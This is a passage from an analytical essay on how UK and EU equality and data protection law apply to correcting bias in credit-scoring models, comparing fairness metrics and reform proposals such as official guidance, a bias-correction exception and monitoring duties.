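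The measure has a great practical advantage over equalised odds because it doesn't require the lender to know who would have repaid. It needs only the decisions, people's groups, and the facts used to sort them into categories. Amazon has added it to SageMaker Clarify, its software for checking models for bias.

The size of the disparity is harder to interpret because it depends on how large the group is. If group B made up a tenth of the applicants instead of half, the same overall approval rates of 74% and 40% would give a disparity of 15 points instead of 35. So a court could not sensibly set the same limit for every minority.

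The more serious difficulty is choosing the categories. In the earlier example of a blind model that approved everyone in the north and refused everyone in the south, group A's approval rate was 60 percentage points higher. If the lender sorts applicants by area, the disparity disappears, because everyone in the same area gets the same decision. But the parties would be arguing about whether area is a fair basis for comparison. The formula is useful because the lender must state its choice openly to apply it, but a judge cannot use it to decide whether that choice was right.

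### Metrics that preserve or challenge inequality

*Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) divides fairness metrics into two kinds. A metric is "bias preserving" if a model that perfectly reproduced the recorded outcomes would always pass, whatever inequality the records contain. Equalised odds is an example. Metrics that this model could fail, including demographic parity and conditional demographic disparity, are "bias transforming".

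In the first section's example, 80% of majority applicants and 60% of minority applicants would repay, so a model that predicted repayment perfectly would satisfy equalised odds but fail demographic parity by 20 percentage points.

Wachter and her co-authors argue that EU equality law aims at substantive equality, so an organisation that relies on a bias-preserving metric should have to justify accepting the existing inequality. However, what the outcome data record matters more than which category the metric belongs to. The argument is persuasive when the records are human decisions, as in the DWP analysis, where the "correct" answer was whatever staff had decided. It is less persuasive for loan repayments, because a default is a real event even if past discrimination helped to cause it.

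Weerts and colleagues reply to this line of work in a 2023 paper subtitled *Why the Law is not a Decision Tree*. They point out that metrics and court judgments both rest on moral assumptions that often go unstated, and that lawyers tend to overestimate what technical corrections can do. A metric can help show a disadvantage, but a court must also decide whether the law covers the characteristic and the activity, whether the discrimination is direct or indirect, and whether the organisation has a justification. EU law gives little concrete guidance on justification.

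The two sides disagree less than the papers' titles suggest, because Wachter and her co-authors offer their measure as evidence, not as a test of legality. The greater danger is that developers will treat the measure as a target and lower the cut-off for group B until the figure reaches zero, because a good score is no defence to a claim of direct discrimination.

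## Which changes to law or practice would resolve the conflict?

No single proposal would let the lender both correct its model by ethnicity and hold the ethnicity data it needs to do so. Many lenders could still make considerable progress under present law, because the safest corrections apply one rule to everybody and need ethnicity data only for testing. The hardest case is a model that underrates one group because it lacks information that nobody can find. A British lender would probably need changes to both the Equality Act and data protection law to correct that model openly by group with legal certainty.

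The table gives short answers for each proposal.

| Proposal | Answers the treatment question? | Answers the data question? | Main new risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official guidance | For testing and redesign, but it cannot legalise group-specific thresholds | Mostly, in the UK | A court may disagree with it |
| Procedure for lawful modelling | By avoiding group-based decisions | No, it relies on existing exceptions | The firm decides which inputs are legitimate |
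| Search for a fairer model | Mostly | No | Lucky results and hidden proxies |
| Duty to "do no harm" | No | Partly, in the EU | Paperwork in place of results |
| Exception for bias correction | Yes | Only if data law changes too | Firms correct too much |
| More protected characteristics | No, it adds to the problem | No | Nobody knows what to test |
| Duty on firms to monitor results | No | Yes, if it authorises collection | Published figures that change nothing |
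| EU technical standards | No | No | A false sense of safety |

### Clearer official guidance

In its 2020 review, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation recommended government guidance on how the Equality Act applies to algorithms, including which techniques for correcting bias are lawful. With so little case law, organisations had to find the right balance themselves or follow international standards that might not fit UK law. Lord Sales, a Supreme Court judge, and others had called for a new regulator for algorithms. The Centre disagreed, because the problems differ between sectors and software is usually only part of how a decision is made.

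In a written answer to Parliament, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2021), the government said that the Act already covered algorithms because it applies to how an employer or service provider acts, whatever tools it uses. The government said that the courts should interpret the law and that it had no plans to amend the Act. It added that the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces the Act, was preparing guidance on algorithms for the public sector. Public-sector guidance was little help to a private lender, and four years later Sargeant and Magnusson still found no UK guidance on using protected attributes in automated decisions.

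Guidance would help most where firms are more cautious than the law requires. The Centre found that some organisations did not collect protected attributes because they wrongly believed data protection law forbade it. Guidance could correct that belief and confirm that a lender may test its model by group, replace a biased target variable or add better inputs.

But guidance cannot make a group-specific threshold lawful, because it has to follow statute and case law, and *James v Eastleigh* rules out good motives as a defence. It also cannot settle whether a lender may train a model with a fairness penalty, because a regulator's opinion would not bind a court. A test case could settle that, and the Commission does bring test cases where the law is unclear. In 2020, however, it had the resources for only a few large investigations, and it had no programme of work on the risks of data-driven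 technology.

The Centre recognised that guidance might not be enough. It said it would be "unacceptable" for organisations to have to monitor bias without a proportionate way to correct it. If that happened, it wanted the government to consider new regulations or an amendment to the Act.

### A procedure for building a lawful model

Sargeant and Magnusson recommend three steps for developers. They reason that a lender may be entitled to act on real differences between applicants, but is responsible for the errors its own model adds.

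1. Check that the target and every input are legitimate for this purpose.
2. Build as accurate a model as is reasonable from the legitimate inputs, and try to keep its errors from falling more heavily on one group.
3. Compare results between groups. If a difference remains, decide whether it is legitimate. If it isn't, add more legitimate inputs or, if necessary, don't use the model.

An input passes the first step if it would still be used in a perfect model of the outcome. Hair length fails for loans because it has no plausible effect on repayment. A postcode passes for flood insurance because it carries information about the land, but it fails for university admissions. A lender that took this step would not have given its model the supermarket data.

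The Finnish credit case shows how a tribunal might apply this step. The tribunal accepted income, spending, debts, assets and type of employment contract as relevant to an applicant's ability to repay. It rejected place of residence because the bank had no evidence that general data about an area proved anything about one resident. It rejected first language because it divided applicants on ethnic lines. It also rejected age, although it thought age might be relevant for young people with short credit histories.

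For the second step, Sargeant and Magnusson define a measure called conditional estimation parity. Let ε be the model's estimate of a person's probability of repaying minus the true probability, and let L stand for the legitimate inputs. The measure requires

E(ε | A = a, L = l) = E(ε | L = l), for every group a

where E means the average. Among people with the same legitimate inputs, the model must not underestimate one group more than another.

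Suppose the model gives a score of 0.70 to everyone with a steady job and low debts, and two groups of equal size fit that description. In group A 70% repay, and in group B 80% do. The average error is zero for group A and −10 percentage points for group B, so the model fails. Comparing scores alone would not reveal this difference, since everyone has the same score. The lender should look for information that explains the difference, such as rent payments, and add it to the model for all applicants.

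Nobody knows an individual's true probability of repaying, but the lender can estimate the average for a group from repayment records. In practice, then, the measure is close to calibration. Like calibration, it is limited because the lender has records only for people it approved.

The procedure mostly avoids the treatment question, because the finished model applies the same rule to everyone. The data question remains, because the lender needs ethnicity data for the second and third steps. Sargeant and Magnusson say only that UK law may allow lenders to use such data to review equality between groups.

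Much also depends on what counts as "legitimate". The Finnish tribunal excluded sex because the law prohibits its use, even though women scored higher than men. Sargeant and Magnusson take this to mean that sex should not be part of the "true" model, but in doing so they present a legal rule as a fact about who repays. In less clear cases, the lender will be the first to decide which inputs belong in the "true" model.

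### Searching for an equally accurate model

Two models can be equally accurate and still treat groups very differently. If one wrongly refuses 10 good borrowers in group A and 30 in group B, and another wrongly refuses 20 in each, both make 40 mistakes. A lender that picked the first without looking for the second would have disadvantaged group B without gaining any accuracy.

Weerts and colleagues cite work by Emily Black and others that calls for US law to require a reasonable search for less discriminatory algorithms. British law has no explicit duty of this kind, but courts already ask about less harmful alternatives when an organisation tries to justify indirect discrimination. A documented search would therefore help the lender defend its model, and a claimant could use the lack of a search against the lender.

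There is some evidence that better alternatives exist. The clinic schedule that shortened waits for the worst-off group cost about the same as the ordinary one, and Obermeyer and colleagues found that changing the target nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk patients. In both cases, though, researchers changed the system's objective rather than training many similar models and finding a fairer one among them. Neither result means that every search will succeed. In the earlier two-score example, any rule that approves more of group B loses the lender money.

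A search can also select a model that only appears fairer. Suppose a developer trains 50 models that all have a true gap of 10 percentage points, and measures each on a separate sample with a standard error of 3 points. The smallest measured gap will typically be about 3 points, by chance. The developer has to test the chosen model again on new people, which means collecting more ethnicity data.

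Choosing the model with the smallest gap from among thousands can also have the same effect as a fairness penalty. The selected model may be the one that relies most on choice of supermarket, which would raise the same legal doubts as training with the protected attribute. Restricting the search to inputs with a plausible effect on repayment reduces this risk.

### A duty to "do no harm"

Weerts and colleagues suggest replacing the current duty not to discriminate with a positive duty to prevent discrimination. An organisation might have to justify any target associated with a protected characteristic, account for differences in accuracy when building the model, and justify how it turns predictions into decisions. It would have to show that it had taken appropriate and effective steps, instead of showing only that its system had no discriminatory effects.

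They take as their model an employer's duty to make reasonable accommodation for disabled workers. The employer must take active steps in proportion to its size, and failing to do so counts as discrimination. They also mention Australia, which since 2022 has required reasonable and proportionate measures to eliminate sex discrimination in employment.

A duty to prevent discrimination would end the advantage that firms now gain from never checking for it. It could also help organisations that use AI systems in the EU. They can rely on Article 4a but often have no legal obligation to serve as their lawful basis for processing data under the GDPR, and the duty could provide one.

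The duty does not settle whether a lender may treat groups differently. If the only effective correction is a lower cut-off for group B, a British lender would have to act without being certain that the law allows that correction. Lawmakers would also have to keep the ban on indirect discrimination alongside the duty. Otherwise, when a lender had taken every reasonable step, members of group B could still face a disparity that the lender cannot justify and have no claim against it.

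### An exception for bias correction

An exception in the Equality Act could answer the treatment question directly. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation suggested that an amendment might clarify what positive action means for algorithms, but did not draft one.

The case for a narrow exception, which would cover only the correction of errors in the model, is much stronger than the case for a wide one. In the earlier example, where a score of 0.4 meant a 40% chance of repayment in group A but 60% in group B, a narrow exception would let the lender treat the score as 0.6 for group B. Nobody would lose a loan to an applicant with a worse average chance of repaying. A wide exception would let the lender equalise approval rates even when its scores are accurate, and so approve some applicants while refusing others with the same chance of repaying.

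Section 158 may already allow lenders to make a proportionate correction, so the exception would mainly give them certainty. Employers would gain more, because section 159 forbids them to have a policy of favouring one group. Ministers can use regulations under section 158 only to exclude kinds of action from it, so a wider protection would probably need an Act of Parliament.

The lender would have to prove the error. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between repayment rates of 40% and 60% at the 5% significance level, it would need repayment records for about 95 people in each group who scored 0.4. For rates of 40% and 45%, it would need about 1,500 in each. Since it normally refuses people with that score, it would first have to lend to some of them as an experiment.

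Changing the Equality Act alone would not be enough. The lender must know each applicant's ethnicity to apply the correction, and the UK's equality monitoring condition does not cover decisions about individuals. Parliament would have to create a matching exception in data protection law, or leave the lender to obtain explicit consent. Applicants would also have a reason to misstate their ethnicity, and a lender would probably struggle to check their answers without causing offence or more serious harm.

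### More protected characteristics

In *The Need to Update the Equality Act 2010*, Krupiy (2024) writes about people whom the Act doesn't protect at all. A model might, for example, give lower scores to people who wear certain shoe sizes. The lending software Lenddo gave higher scores to people who avoided one-word subject lines in their emails, on the theory that they cared about details. Krupiy argues that this could penalise single parents, carers and people who work very long hours.

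Krupiy would treat any attribute or combination of attributes as a protected characteristic if its use reduces someone's opportunities by contributing to structural inequality, meaning inequality that institutions help to produce. The attribute would only have to influence the decision materially, and members of a group could share it to different degrees. Courts could apply a test of how the system was built and reached its decision, a test of the harm it did, or both.

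This would close a gap, but Krupiy does not discuss correcting models, which the proposal would make harder. If the new characteristics worked like race and sex, each would give more people a possible claim of direct discrimination when a lender adjusted its model. The lender also couldn't list in advance what it had to test, because whether shoe size is protected would depend on how a particular model used it. If shoe size were an input, the lender would already have that data, but it would need to know much more about the people affected to find out whether using it contributes to inequality.

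### Monitoring duties and technical standards

Parliament could require private firms to measure their results by group. It already requires large employers to publish their gender pay gap, but relying on publication has risks. Close the Gap, which works on women's employment in Scotland, argues in its *Response to the UK Government consultation on equal pay and pay discrimination* (2026) that reporting has had the "perverse effect" of making pay discrimination less visible and less acknowledged as a cause of the gap. This is a campaigner's judgement, but it is plausible because a single average mixes unequal pay for the same work with differences in the jobs that men and women do. An employer can therefore blame the whole gap on the difference in jobs.

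In 2024 the UK government promised a draft Equality (Race and Disability) Bill, which would extend pay gap reporting to ethnicity and disability for employers with at least 250 staff. Such a law would give these employers a reason to collect data they could also use to test promotion software for discrimination. The data would not cover rejected job applicants or a lender's customers.

A duty on lenders to monitor for bias would settle whether they may collect the data they need, if it expressly authorised them to do so. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation also proposed opening the Secure Research Service, run by the Office for National Statistics, to more organisations that want to evaluate bias. Some firms could then avoid building their own files of sensitive data. Neither measure would settle what a lender may do when it finds a gap between groups.

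In the EU, technical standards will supply much of the detail that the AI Act leaves out. *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) explains that the European Commission gave this task to the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in March 2023. Their committees have considerable discretion but must stay within the Act. Article 10 covers a system's data, while the Act regulates biased outputs directly only where a system keeps learning after launch and its outputs may influence its later inputs.

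Fairness metrics mostly compare outputs. A provider could therefore follow a standard on data and still sell a model that refuses too many people in group B, which is why Meding warns of "a false sense of safety". The provider may not know how its customers will use the system. Following a standard can help the provider show that it complies with the AI Act, but the equality directives would still apply to the results.

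### Objections to correcting by group

#### Does it wrong individuals?

Some people object to any correction by group because it treats individuals as representatives of a category. *Fairness in Agreement With European Values* (Bringas Colmenarejo, Nannini and colleagues, 2022) describes individual fairness, the standard that people who are similar apart from their protected characteristics should receive similar treatment. The 50 low scorers in group A whom the lender refused when it equalised approval rates can appeal to this standard.

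One reply is that every model judges people by what others like them have done. The Finnish tribunal said that assessing creditworthiness means examining a person's own credit behaviour, income and assets, and that a lender may not rely solely on statistics about other people. But this criticism applies to crude models in general, and it doesn't explain why the 50 should be disadvantaged by a correction.

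A better reply is that if the model underrates group B, a correction brings the lender closer to individual fairness, because people in different groups with equal scores were not really similar. This reply works for the narrow exception but fails when the scores are accurate. The lender then needs a separate argument about past injustice, of the kind that positive action law requires.

#### Will firms just go through the motions?

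Legal protection for firms that test and correct their models could reward firms for models that only appear fair. Meding describes "fairness hacking", in which a developer chooses whichever metric makes the model look fair. The lender in the first section could publish its result for equalised odds and leave out the two metrics its model failed.

Lawmakers could make this harder by requiring firms to choose their metric before testing, give reasons, and report results for the other metrics. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues discuss the Fairness Compass, a decision tree for selecting a metric that would leave a record of each choice. An auditor could check that record, but someone who knows the setting would still have to judge whether the choices were sensible. Protection should also depend on whether the firm reduces the disparity, so a firm that documents a gap every year but never reduces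 it should not be protected.

#### Does it expose the people it should help?

Leaks and misuse of sensitive data mainly threaten the minorities whom testing is meant to help, but the risk is much greater under some proposals than others. Suppose a lender has 100,000 applicants a year, one in six of them from a minority. A test on a sample of 850 people creates about 140 records of minority applicants, which the lender can delete afterwards. A group-specific threshold requires the ethnicity of all 100,000 applicants, including nearly 17,000 from minorities, every year it is in use.

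Encrypted testing can reduce the risk further. Refusing to collect the data also harms the same minorities, because nobody will find out if a model is rejecting them. The objection is therefore a good reason to prefer corrections that need the data only briefly, but a weak reason to oppose testing.

#### Should the organisation be using the system at all?

A firm that concentrates on adjusting a model may never ask whether it needs one. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues report a concern that apparently successful technical solutions will hinder the pursuit of actual fairness. In IFOW's *Reviewing bias is welcome* (2020), an independent adviser to the Centre's review welcomed many of its conclusions but thought its focus on the word "bias" had kept it from going far enough. Sargeant and Magnusson make the legal point that finding a less discriminatory algorithm is no substitute for looking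 at less discriminatory alternatives, which may include doing without an algorithm.

The last step of their own procedure can end with a decision not to use the model. Testing can also supply the evidence for stopping, as it did when Essex Police paused its live facial recognition.

Abandoning a model does not remove discrimination if the people who replace it are prejudiced. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation found it far from clear whether algorithms carry more or less risk of bias than the human decisions they replace. In the north–south example, the blind model doubled the gap the staff had produced, so the lender would have done better to keep its staff. With a different cut-off or target, the model could have produced the smaller gap. To compare the two, the lender has to measure both the staff's and the model's decisions by ethnicity.
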